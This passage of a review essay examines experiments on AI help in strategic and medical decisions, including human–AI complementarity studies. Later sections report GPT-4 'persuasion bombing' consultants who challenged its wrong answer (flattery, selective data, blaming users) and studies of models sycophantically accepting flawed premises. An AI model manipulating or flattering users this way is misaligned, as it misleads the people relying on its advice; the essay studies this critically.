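Camuffo and colleagues try to explain the contrast with the chat logs. Of the PhD holders with Aristotle, 64% sent only one message, compared with 34% of those with GPT-4o, which suggests that they handed the task over to it. Experienced managers, they argue, used the system to test and refine their own ideas. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because requests for evaluation or refinement made up 36% of messages in both groups. The paper presents this share as low for PhD holders, against a comparison figure of 41%, and as high for experienced managers, against one of 26%.

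The three-assistant system didn't restore the variety that AI-assisted work tends to lose, but training in causal reasoning might restore some of it. Some of the same researchers worked with OpenAI on an experiment with 1,053 first-year students of economics, finance and management. According to Bocconi University, students who used AI received higher evaluations, while those trained in causal reasoning produced ideas that differed more from their peers'. Executives have far more experience than first-year students, so the training may affect them differently.

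### Judging two start-ups against the clock

In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim tested whether AI helps people choose between two options, and whether it helps more when they are in a hurry.

The 348 participants, also from Prolific, had all held jobs with some responsibility for business strategy. They watched pitch videos for two start-ups that had sought funding on Kickstarter in 2023. One pitched Vitaloop, a water bottle with a built-in filter, which reached its funding goal, was delivered on time and later sold in shops. The other pitched Tidee, a charging and storage product for power sockets, which did none of these things. For each start-up, participants listed pros and cons as an investor might and gave each a weight from 0 to 7. Then they picked the start-up they expected to do better.

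Kanis and colleagues randomly assigned participants to work either without AI or with a GPT-4o chatbot that had the transcript of each video. They also randomly chose some participants to work under time limits of three minutes per start-up, including the time to watch the video, and 20 seconds for the final choice. The rest could take as long as they liked.

Kanis and colleagues used the lists to study each person's mental representation, the simplified picture of a problem that they reason with. They sorted every pro and con into one of ten categories, such as market size, costs, funding and value to the customer. Breadth is the number of categories a person used, counted separately for the two start-ups, so the maximum is 20. Depth is the average number of points per category used. Somebody who lists two points about customers and one about the industry has a breadth of 2 and a depth of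 1.5. Foresight is whether the person picked Vitaloop.

| | No limit, alone | No limit, with AI | Time limit, alone | Time limit, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 4.1 | 9.4 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Depth | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Felt time pressure | 2.1 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Information overload | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Picked the successful start-up | 62% | 66% | 54% | 65% |

When time was unlimited, AI more than doubled breadth and cut depth by a third. The extra points were often ones people tend to overlook. The share of points about topics other than the customer and the market, such as costs, operations and funding, rose from 17% to 42%.

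But much of this effect was built into the experiment. The chatbot was instructed to answer any request for pros and cons with ten of each, one for each of the ten categories that Kanis and colleagues used to measure breadth. A participant who copied out both full lists without thinking about either company would have scored the maximum breadth of 20 and a depth of 2, which is below the average depth for people working alone. The scores show that people took material from the chatbot, but they are much weaker evidence that people came to understand the start-ups more broadly.

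The memory results support the same conclusion. Kanis and colleagues tested how well participants remembered items from their lists, apparently with a top score of 2. With a time limit, people working alone scored 1.99, while people with AI scored 1.44 for the points they had written themselves and 1.20 for the chatbot's. People with AI also felt less ownership of their lists. People probably cannot vet a reason that they cannot recall a few minutes after writing it down.

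AI also made people's lists less like the average list, which probably doesn't contradict the evidence that AI makes ideas more alike. The measure compares each person's list with the average across everyone, whether or not they used AI, and a list that covers unusually many categories is almost by definition far from that average (the correlation between breadth and similarity to the average was −0.80). AI users could all have moved away from the average in the same direction.

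Time pressure removed most of the gain in breadth. AI users covered 5.3 more categories than people working alone when they had unlimited time, but only 0.9 more when they had three minutes. Depth hardly changed with the time limit. AI users with the time limit felt the most rushed and overloaded, presumably because they had to watch, ask, read and write in the same three minutes. With no time limit, AI users reported as much overload as people who worked alone under the time limit.

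### Did AI improve their foresight?

Kanis and colleagues found no significant effect of AI on foresight, and they call their results a cautionary case. However, their experiment was too small to rule out a large effect. With unlimited time, AI users did 4 percentage points better, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 18. With a time limit, they did 10.5 points better, with a range from a loss of 4 to a gain of 25. A gain of 10 points would matter a great deal to an investor, and an experiment of this size would often fail to detect it.

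Uneven exclusions add to the doubt. Kanis and colleagues excluded 37% of the people who had both a chatbot and a time limit, compared with less than 8% of each other group. Many of those excluded had failed to finish the task or had not used the chatbot. Leaving them out could overstate the AI's benefit, because it removed the people who coped worst with it. With everyone included, the advantage under time pressure shrinks from 10.5 points to about 7.

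In a repeat of the experiment with a different pair of products, a successful milk frother and an unsuccessful electric wagon, AI did significantly improve foresight under time pressure. It improved both people's choices and a finer measure based on how likely they thought each start-up was to succeed. Kanis and colleagues mention this only in an endnote, but it deserves more prominence because it means the headline result depends partly on which two products people looked at.

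The trial's weakness is that it used a single pair of products. The right answer was Vitaloop, the water bottle, for all 348 participants, so anything that made people like water bottles or dislike socket organisers would have counted as foresight. A chatbot that wrote more appealing pros for one product would have changed the score without improving anybody's judgment. Dozens of pairs would be needed to distinguish better judgment from these effects.

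### AI help with defining the problem

In the first two experiments, the researchers set the problem. Managers usually have to identify the problem themselves, and Sako objected to the proposal, as described earlier, on the grounds that this step determines what any later search can find. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports a trial with 305 MBA students that tests the effect of using AI at this step.

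Kim, Lin and Wu (2024) registered what appears to be the same trial in advance, under the title *LLMs in Strategic Decision Making*. In their plan, students read a short case about a company with falling profits, explain why they are falling, list the company's strategic options and choose the best. One group works without AI, a second uses a language model for both the causes and the options, and a third uses it only for the options. The second and third groups therefore differ only in whether AI helps explain the falling profits.

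AI increased the number of alternatives students came up with. Strategic focus fell when AI also helped define the problem, but the researchers observed no such fall when students used it only to generate and evaluate ideas. The paper's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

Kim and colleagues planned to record how many of each student's options were strategic rather than operational, and what share of the total these made up. If strategic focus means the share, it can fall without any loss of strategic options. A student who lists 3 strategic options out of 4 has a share of 75%. With AI, the same student might list 4 out of 8, which lowers the share to 50% but adds a strategic option. A fall in the number of strategic options would be more worrying, because careful checking can't recover an option that isn't on the list.

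The proposed explanation is anchoring, meaning that students keep their search for solutions close to the model's account of the problem. Suppose the drone maker from the earlier example asks a chatbot why its profits are falling, and the chatbot lists slow repairs, idle stock and weak marketing. The obvious options are then faster repairs, less stock and better marketing, and nobody asks whether the firm should sell drones at all.

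The researchers arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, so it still needs a test. AI may instead have lowered focus somewhat in both groups, but by enough to detect in only one. A direct comparison of the two AI groups would settle that. Even so, managers could take the precaution the researchers' explanation suggests with almost no effort, by writing down what they think the problem is before they open the chatbot.

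### Missing comparisons

An AI-only group would have been easy to add. For the food-waste task, the researchers could have asked GPT-4o for a few hundred plans and mixed them in with the others for the experts to rate. They could then have compared the average rating of the AI-only plans with the 3.04 that managers with GPT-4o achieved. The start-up experiment would also have needed more pairs, because a model that answers a single question consistently is either right every time or wrong every time.

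The trials also don't report how many bad suggestions people accepted, which is the most important measure for the second half of the proposal. Nor do they report planting flawed suggestions to test this. The chat logs from the Aristotle trial might still allow a rough count. Experts could mark the weak causal claims in the AI's messages, then check which ones appeared in the revised plans and whether experienced managers had removed more of them.

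Real outcomes are almost as rare in these trials. The food-waste start-ups were fictional, and the INSEAD trial assessed the kinds of options students listed, not the results of a company following them. Only Kanis and colleagues scored choices against actual outcomes, and they had one result per pair.

Another trial from Bocconi, registered as *Theory-Based Acquisition Strategies* (2025), should provide evidence on outcomes. It assigns at least 400 managers in medical technology and biotech to use web search alone, with GPT-5.4, or with Aristotle. They assess an acquisition that the drug company Biogen completed in November 2025. The researchers planned to finish collecting data at the end of November 2026, and the registration, last updated in May, contains no results.

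The main measure of accuracy will be the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. A manager who gives the deal an 80% chance of succeeding scores 0.04 if it succeeds and 0.64 if it doesn't. The long-run scores depend on seven objectives that the board set for the three years after the deal, so they will not be available before the last quarter of 2028.

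The design again has no AI-only group, and everyone judges a single case. Using only one case could be a serious problem if Aristotle makes managers more optimistic, as it did in the food-waste trial. If the Biogen deal goes well, the most optimistic managers will get the best scores and Aristotle will appear to have improved their judgment, but the same optimism will look like poor judgment if the deal goes badly.

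## Does the pair beat the better of the two alone?

Unlike the managers' trials, a study that compares people alone, AI alone, and the two together can show whether people add anything to AI. The best evidence of this kind comes from outside business, mostly from medicine.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled experiments that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the pair together. They searched three databases for work published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found 5,126 papers. Only 74 qualified, because a paper had to report all three results as numbers. These papers contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons.

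On average, the pair beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever party was better alone (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). These figures are in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the pair would score 6.4 points more than the person and 2.3 points less than the better of the two. The pair therefore showed augmentation, which means beating the person alone, but not complementarity, which means beating both parties alone and which Vaccaro and colleagues call synergy. According to the preprint, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, the shortfall stays between 0.19 and 0.28 whichever single result, experiment or paper is left out.

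The test is slightly biased against the pair. Vaccaro and colleagues picked the better party from the same results that they then compared with the pair, so a lucky score by either party can raise the score the pair has to beat. A firm has to choose between its manager and its model before it knows which will do better.

The average also covers very different tasks. The pair did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27 when people had to choose from a fixed set of options, but better by 0.19 when they had to create something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain could be due to chance, as it rests on 34 comparisons, but the difference between the two kinds of task is significant (*p* = 0.006). The proposal starts with generating ideas, but the manager's part is to choose from a list, which is the kind of task where pairs did worse.

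Whether people or the AI did better alone made a bigger difference. When people did better, the pair beat them by 0.46, but when the AI did better, the pair fell 0.54 short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the tasks differed but the interface and the AI's accuracy (73%) stayed the same. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

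Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, the proposal depends on managers being better than the model at judging causes. Nobody has established that they are, and the reasoning models in the analogy experiment were better than the students at choosing the right story.

### Updates and a dispute

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that the shortfall disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022–23, which hints at progress.

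The same researchers' update doesn't support this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover only generative AI, and almost none of their 420 papers were in the earlier analysis. The pair beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better of the two alone (−0.52 to −0.18). Without eight outlying experiments, the shortfall is 0.20. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples. The bigger weakness is that only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of the models are probably well behind current ones.

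*AutoAnalysis* has one result that favours the proposal. Pairs did better, relative to the better of the two alone, when people and AI handled different parts of a task (*p* = 0.031). The 2024 analysis had only three such experiments, too few to tell whether dividing the task helped. But the *AutoAnalysis* researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the result as something to test in future experiments.

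Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the 2024 result is too pessimistic. They went back to its 74 papers and found that the typical experiment gave people about 30 tasks in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 papers included such feedback. The pair came out 0.12 ahead of the better party when people got feedback and 0.17 behind when they didn't, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers, with the pair 0.30 ahead with feedback (based on 24 comparisons) and 0.31 behind without it. None of the experiments varied the feedback, so something else about those studies could explain the difference.

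Even if Berger and colleagues are right, their finding gives strategists little reassurance. They warn that people learn poorly from noisy or delayed feedback, which is the only kind the drone maker will get. Its manager is in much the same position as the people who got explanations but no feedback, the condition in which pairs did worst.

Reviews of medical studies are no more encouraging. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reviewed ten studies and concluded that clinicians with a model did not always beat the model alone. Liu and colleagues pooled 52 health-care studies of AI in general and found complementarity less often than expected, according to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*.

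### Doctors with a model's list of diagnoses

Diagnosis closely resembles the proposal, in that a model lists possible causes of a patient's symptoms and a doctor judges which one fits. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians had an hour for up to six written cases. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

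One possible explanation was that the physicians didn't know how to use the model. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) therefore built a version of GPT-4 that listed five diagnoses, compared them with the doctor's own, and set out where the two agreed and disagreed. They tested it with the same cases and scoring, and the 70 physicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when they gave their own answers first, and 85% when the AI went first. The better design closed most of the gap, but the AI alone still scored highest (87% in the paper's results, 90% in its abstract). Its lead over the pairs was not statistically significant, and its score comes from only 30 responses, so the pairs may have been about as good.

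*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the proposal. In it, 101 radiologists in the United States diagnosed 20 cases from scans and a short description. One group worked alone. The others saw either GPT-4's best guess, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Compared with working alone, the list improved accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and the step-by-step reasoning by 12.2 points. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists. Spitzer and colleagues cite a similar finding from *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), where doctors who saw a model's list sometimes did worse than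 the model.

The right diagnosis was at the top of GPT-4's list in 13 of the 20 cases and lower down in another 3. A checker should help in those 3 cases by picking it out. But when the diagnosis at the top of the list was wrong, the radiologists gave it as their own answer 63–80% of the time. They repeated a wrong answer 25–31% of the time when GPT-4 gave a best guess, and 30% of the time when it gave step-by-step reasoning.

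Some of this may not be deference, because Spitzer and colleagues counted any match with the model's answer, including mistakes a radiologist might have made unaided. GPT-4 also made errors on different cases in the three formats. Among cases where it was right in every format or wrong in every format, radiologists with the list did about as well as those with the reasoning (96% and 94%). The list's poor overall result is therefore partly due to GPT-4 putting worse answers at the top.

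Doctors and strategists both work from incomplete evidence, and both have to ask whether a proposed cause would produce what they see. The main difference is that every radiology case had a known right answer, and a standard textbook covered 80% of them. In the trials by Goh and Everett, only the final diagnosis had a known right answer, and graders judged the rest, which is closer to how people assess a strategy. The drone maker's decision has no known right answer, and the company's best option may not be on any list. Jain (2025) argues in *Collaborative Causal Sensemaking* that pairs often fall short where judgment is subjective and checking takes a lot of work, though the paper adds no data of its own.

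On the other hand, written cases give the doctor no information that the model lacks. In practice, a doctor can examine the patient, and a manager knows things about the firm that no case description contains. These trials may understate what a well-informed person can add.

Forecasting would be a useful middle ground because it has no textbook answers but can be checked against real outcomes. Anyone could use the public predictions from the Kickstarter study to test whether averaging the people's and the models' forecasts is more accurate than either alone. That wouldn't show what happens when a manager sees the model's forecast before deciding.

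### When a weaker checker lowers the result

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out when a pair can win. Their setting is a yes-or-no question on which the person and the AI each give an answer before someone makes a final decision. If the final decision always follows the two when they agree, only disagreements matter:

pair's accuracy − AI's accuracy = P(person overrules the AI and the AI is wrong) − P(person overrules the AI and the AI is right)

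The same equation also applies to the pair and the person, with the roles reversed. Complementarity requires both differences to be positive, so the person must overrule the AI more often when it is wrong than when it is right, and give way to it more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven sets of medical data. Doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. The last two columns give the number of times a doctor kept the first diagnosis when the AI disagreed.

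| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Pair | Rightly overruled the AI | Wrongly overruled the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
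| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

The pair won in exactly the three tasks where doctors alone were better than the AI, which fits the 2024 meta-analysis. (In five of the seven, including all four losses, the AI was simulated.)

Campagner and colleagues attribute the four losses to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their own counts suggest that the doctors lost because they ignored good advice, not because they gave in to bad advice. Across those four tasks, doctors who were right at first and then saw a wrong answer from the AI kept their own diagnosis 86% of the time. When the doctors were wrong and the AI was right, they switched only 34% of the time. The radiologists who saw a list seem to have made the opposite mistake of following bad advice, and either mistake can make the pair do worse than the model alone.

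### What changes as models improve

A checker whose skill stays the same can go from helping to hurting as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that a manager corrects 40% of a model's wrong answers and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones.

| Model alone | Wrong answers corrected, per 100 cases | Right answers spoiled, per 100 cases | Pair | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
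| 60% | 16 | 3 | 73% | +13 |
| 80% | 8 | 4 | 84% | +4 |
| 90% | 4 | 4.5 | 89.5% | −0.5 |
| 95% | 2 | 4.75 | 92.25% | −2.75 |

A more accurate model leaves the manager fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. If the model is right with probability *a*, and the manager corrects a share *d* of its errors and spoils a share *s* of its right answers, the pair beats the model alone only when *d* ÷ *s* is greater than *a* ÷ (1 − *a*). At 80% accuracy, the manager has to be more than 4 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, and at 95%, more than 19 times. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, as in the analogy experiment.

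This comparison counts every error equally. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a firm may still want a person who lowers average accuracy if that person catches rare and very costly mistakes. The earlier calculation of error costs applies to such cases.

*Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied how a model's own ability relates to its use of a human partner. A model and a person each controlled a figure in a small maze, and the team succeeded if either figure reached the exit within ten turns. On each turn the model either moved its own figure or gave the move to the person, nearly always with a suggested direction. Working alone, GPT 5.6 Sol, Command A+ and Qwen 3.8 27B each finished at least 98% of mazes, while Command R finished 22%.

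The three strong models gave the person the first move about 80% of the time when the person had a shorter route to the exit, and at most 5% of the time otherwise. Command R did not show this pattern. Teams with Command R finished 22.5% of mazes when both figures started equally far from the exit, about the same as Command R alone, and 45% when the person started closer.

People were still useful to the strong models, but only when the person had a specific advantage. This is at best suggestive for strategy, because the four human players had co-written the paper and nobody measured people playing alone, so the study can't show that the pair beat the better of the two. The roles were also reversed. In the study, the model decided when to involve the person, while in the proposal, a manager decides when to trust the model, without a clear measure of who has the advantage, such as who is closer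 to the exit of a maze.

### Independent errors and private information

The pair can beat a stronger model only if the manager is right in some cases where the model is wrong. Suppose that out of 100 decisions, the model gets 80 right and the manager gets 70 right. If their errors are unrelated, the manager would get 14 of the model's 20 errors right, and a pair that always followed whoever was right would score 94%. If the manager also gets all 20 wrong, the pair can't score above 80% by choosing between their answers, however carefully the manager checks.

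Even if the manager and the AI make independent errors, the manager still has to recognise which of them is right in each case. In the knee-scan study, at least one of the doctor and the AI was right in 95% of cases, but the pair scored only 77% because the doctors couldn't tell when to rely on their own judgement and when to rely on the AI's.

A firm can avoid some of this difficulty by combining the human and AI answers with a fixed rule. Berger and colleagues describe complementarity as well documented when researchers statistically combine independent human and AI judgments. They contrast this with studies where people see the AI's advice and decide for themselves. The results for statistical combination support the ensemble that Sen and colleagues mention as an alternative to filtering a list.

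Independence is easy to lose, on the machine's side as well as the human's. Everett and colleagues told their model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the doctor's answer influenced it anyway. People may also see independence where there is none. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. If both are likely to misread the same shadow on a scan, their agreement is poor evidence that they are right.

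The more dependable advantage is private information. The drone maker's manager may know that several large clients fly over salt water, which ruins motors quickly. Under power by the hour, the firm would pay for those motors, so the best analogy on the list could lose the firm money. A model without this information couldn't have caught the problem, however well it reasoned. But the manager could tell the model about the salt water, and might then get a better answer than by checking the list alone. The manager's lasting advantage is knowledge that is hard to write down, too confidential to share, or not recognised as relevant until someone sees a suggestion it rules out.

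## How professionals come to accept suggestions they should reject

A manager who knows something the model doesn't benefits only if they use that knowledge. In one experiment, management consultants were given every fact they needed, but those who worked with GPT-4 chose the wrong answer more often than those who worked without it.

### A case that GPT-4 got wrong

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment in which 758 Boston Consulting Group (BCG) employees did realistic consulting work. About half did 18 tasks related to launching a new shoe, and GPT-4 raised the quality of their answers by an average of 32%. The other half worked on a case that the researchers and BCG had designed so that consultants would do well and GPT-4 would perform poorly.

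A fictional company wants to know which of its clothing brands has the most potential for growth. A spreadsheet seems to contain the answer, but interviews with company insiders include details that change it. If someone simply pasted the instructions and all the material into GPT-4, it would tend to pick the wrong brand.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 plus training in prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
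| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Quality of argument (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Across both AI groups, 35% chose the wrong brand, compared with 15.5% of those without AI. Participants had good reason to be careful, because the bottom 5% of performers lost a form of recognition that counts towards their annual bonus. Videos and documents on how to write prompts didn't help either. The group that received them did about 11 percentage points worse than the other AI group, although that gap could be chance (*p* = 0.08).

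The researchers knew in advance that GPT-4 would tend to give bad advice on this case, so it works much like a planted error and is good evidence that a model can lead skilled people away from an answer they would have found alone. But one case, chosen for its difficulty, can't show how often this happens in ordinary work. The consultants were also early in their careers. Those with a year or less at BCG were about 12 points less likely to be right, but that figure covers all three groups, so it doesn't establish that experience protects people from bad AI advice in particular.

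### How a bad suggestion gets past the checker

The simplest reason checking fails is that there is too much to check. Suppose the drone maker's manager has half an hour to check 20 analogies. That leaves 90 seconds for each, or about 22 seconds for each of the four causal links in the earlier comparison with razors and jet engines. The manager can skim all 20 or examine a few properly. In the earlier start-up trial, people with a chatbot reported more information overload than people without one, even when they had unlimited time. The BCG consultants with GPT-4 finished 7 to 11 minutes sooner than those without it, rather than using that time for extra checking.

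A fluent causal story makes this worse, because a reader short of time will look for signs of quality instead of testing each link. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had graders score how clear, coherent and persuasive each recommendation was, without telling them which brand was right. Among consultants working alone, right answers averaged 6.0 and wrong ones 5.3, so the score only weakly indicated which answers were right. GPT-4 raised the score of wrong answers by roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points. A wrong recommendation written with GPT-4 would score about 7, higher than a right one written without it. An executive who received both kinds of memo and trusted the better-argued one would often pick the wrong brand.

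People also stay close to whatever they see first, a tendency called anchoring. Earlier sections gave two examples: the radiologists who repeated a wrong diagnosis from the top of GPT-4's list, and the MBA students whose strategic focus fell when AI helped to define the problem. Anchoring may have played a part in the BCG case too. Once GPT-4 has recommended a brand based on the spreadsheet, consultants can treat a remark in the interview notes as a detail to reconcile with that answer when it is a reason to change it.

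A long list can also seem complete. The spreadsheet in the BCG case did, but the decisive information was in the notes. A list of 20 analogies may similarly lead the drone maker's manager to stop asking what is missing and only ask which of the 20 is best. The evidence for this is indirect, because the consultants may have known that the notes mattered and trusted GPT-4 to have read them properly.

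### Arguing with GPT-4

The natural defence is to question the model. Steven Randazzo, Katherine Kellogg and colleagues studied the chat logs from the brand case to see what happened when consultants did this. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* reports that 72 consultants tried to validate GPT-4's advice by asking for justification, pointing out inconsistencies or disagreeing, and that GPT-4 responded by defending its recommendation more strongly. Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues call this "persuasion bombing".

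GPT-4's defence escalated in three steps. After a first objection, it added statistics and other information supporting the same conclusion. If the consultant persisted, its replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort. After further objections, it used a wider mix of arguments and did more to build rapport. The researchers sorted the tactics into Aristotle's three kinds of rhetorical appeal. According to a consultant's summary on the website State of AI, there were 14 separate tactics.

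| Appeal | What GPT-4's replies did |
|---|---|
| Credibility (ethos) | Apologised for an error but treated it as minor, displayed calculations, or blamed the user for leaving out data |
| Logic (logos) | Added comparisons and precise-looking figures, and reframed the analysis to support the original conclusion |
| Emotion (pathos) | Praised the user's judgment, copied their wording, and used "we" as if the two were partners |

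Suppose the drone maker's manager objects that razor-and-blade pricing can't work because the firm will be paying for the spare parts. A reply in this style would thank the manager for a sharp observation, agree that parts are a cost, add a table of profit margins on razors, printer ink and coffee capsules, and recommend the low hourly price again. The manager now has three more businesses to think about but still no answer to the objection. *Validating LLM Output?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes the same danger that large volumes of unrequested data and analysis could overwhelm users and persuade them to override their own expert judgment.

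### What the numbers count

Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, refers to 244 consultants in this study, whereas Walsh refers to 72. The 244 are all those who had GPT-4 for the brand case (119 plus 125), and the 72 are those who tried to validate its advice. So fewer than a third challenged GPT-4 in the chat, though others may have checked its work elsewhere, for example in a spreadsheet.

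Walsh also links a total of 4,339 prompts to the 72. That would be 60 prompts each in a task that took about half an hour, or one every 28 seconds. An average of about 18 each across all 244 consultants is much more plausible. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar total of nearly 5,000 interactions for the 244. The 4,339 prompts probably include many unrelated to validation.

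The number of validation attempts seems to have been far smaller. Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You*, a newsletter from a company that sells training on the subject, reports 132. If that is right, the 72 consultants averaged fewer than two attempts each. Everyone made at least one, which leaves 60 further attempts, so at most 30 consultants can have made three or more. The account of what happens after repeated objections would then be based on a few dozen conversations at best, unless one "attempt" covers several messages.

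### What observation can and cannot show

The logs are good evidence that GPT-4 often defended its answer when challenged, and of how it did so, but weaker evidence that the challenges caused the change in tone. The experiment randomized access to GPT-4, but the consultants chose whether, when, and how often to object. GPT-4's replies might have grown longer and warmer in any extended conversation. To find out, researchers would have to compare replies to objections with replies to neutral follow-up questions at the same point in a chat.

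Persuasion is also hard to tell from explanation, because an honest analyst who was right would show the calculations, admit small slips and bring in more data too. These replies are harmful when the conclusion is wrong, so the most useful test would compare how GPT-4 replies to objections when its answer is right and when it is wrong. If it defended right and wrong answers equally, the consultants could not use its persistence to judge whether an answer was right.

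Randazzo describes users as either persuaded or "simply beaten down enough" to accept the output. Walsh's account does not include a count of how many of the 72 consultants abandoned a sound objection, or a comparison of their accuracy with that of consultants who never objected. Validation may still have helped some of the 72. In the randomised part of the experiment, access to GPT-4 made consultants less accurate, but it is unknown how much of that loss came from persuasion and how much from simply trusting the first answer.

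The education researcher Stephen Downes doubts that the case has a correct answer. That seems too strong, as 84.5% of the consultants without AI chose the same brand, although it is only the answer the designers intended and nobody tested it in a real company. Downes also remarks that a business student might defend an approach against a professor's judgment, just as the model did. This is fair, because asking a person or a model to validate an answer invites them to defend it. A manager who wants to know what is wrong with an analogy should probably ask for the case against it.

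### Models that give way

Downes also points out that the model dates from 2023. Later evidence suggests that persistence is not a fixed trait of language models. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o ended with the right answer in only 27% of cases under sustained misleading pressure. Giving in is the opposite fault to persistence, and it would affect a manager who argues with a model to test it. If the manager wrongly objects to a good analogy, the model may drop it.

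When a model backs down under challenge, that may be only weak evidence that its suggestion was wrong, as some made-up figures show. Suppose 80 of a model's 100 suggestions are right and the manager challenges them all. The model abandons 60% of the wrong ones and 30% of the right ones, which is 12 wrong suggestions and 24 right ones. The share of wrong suggestions among those that remain falls from 20% to 12.5%, but the manager loses two right suggestions for every wrong one removed. If the model never backed down, challenging it would not help the manager tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

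A model can also go along with a mistake before any argument starts. This is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) describes a study based on 30 business scenarios, part of which used flawed instructions from managers to test four models for sycophancy. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and version 3.2 of DeepSeek's chat model. Some challenged the flawed assumptions and others tended to comply. So if a drone maker has already chosen razor-and-blade pricing and asks for analogies to support it, one model might give a warning and another might give 20 supporting examples.

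In the same study, Ozturk Birim and colleagues found that models gave better advice after people had cleared up ambiguities in the request, and that the advice improved most in keeping to the constraints of the problem. Some bad suggestions may therefore start with a vague question. But the researchers scored the advice, mostly with an automated judge they had checked against human judgments, and didn't measure whether managers would act on it.

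Users may not recognise flattery as a problem. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, studied how people respond to manipulative patterns in chatbots. Exaggerated agreement was one cue that helped people recognise these patterns, but they sometimes mistook it for ordinary help. This is a particular problem for the list-and-check proposal because managers have the least reason to examine suggestions that match their own views. The manager and the AI then seem to have reached the same view independently, although one may only be repeating the other.

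Sycophancy and persuasion bombing can be compatible. GPT-4 told one BCG consultant, "You are correct in your assessment", but in replies of this kind it agreed only in tone and did not change its recommendation.

So there is no single answer to whether newer models concede their errors more readily. GPT-4o gave way far too easily on knowledge questions, and the four models from 2025 differed in how they responded when a manager's premise was wrong. Neither test repeats the BCG situation, in which the model has made the mistake and the user is right to object. Managers need a model that gives way to good objections and resists bad ones, and a higher rate of concession is not evidence that a model does this.

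### Who kept control of the analysis

Candelon and colleagues sorted the 244 consultants by how they worked with GPT-4. About 60% were "cyborgs", who went back and forth with it on each part of the task. Another 14% were "centaurs", who did the analysis themselves and asked for help with particular pieces. The remaining 27% were "self-automators", who handed over nearly the whole job.

Centaurs were the most accurate. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one who asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel. Cyborgs did more checking in the usual sense. They questioned GPT-4, pointed out contradictions and asked it to review its own work, but a confident justification of a wrong answer sometimes convinced them. It seems to matter whether the person has their own analysis to compare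 with the model's.

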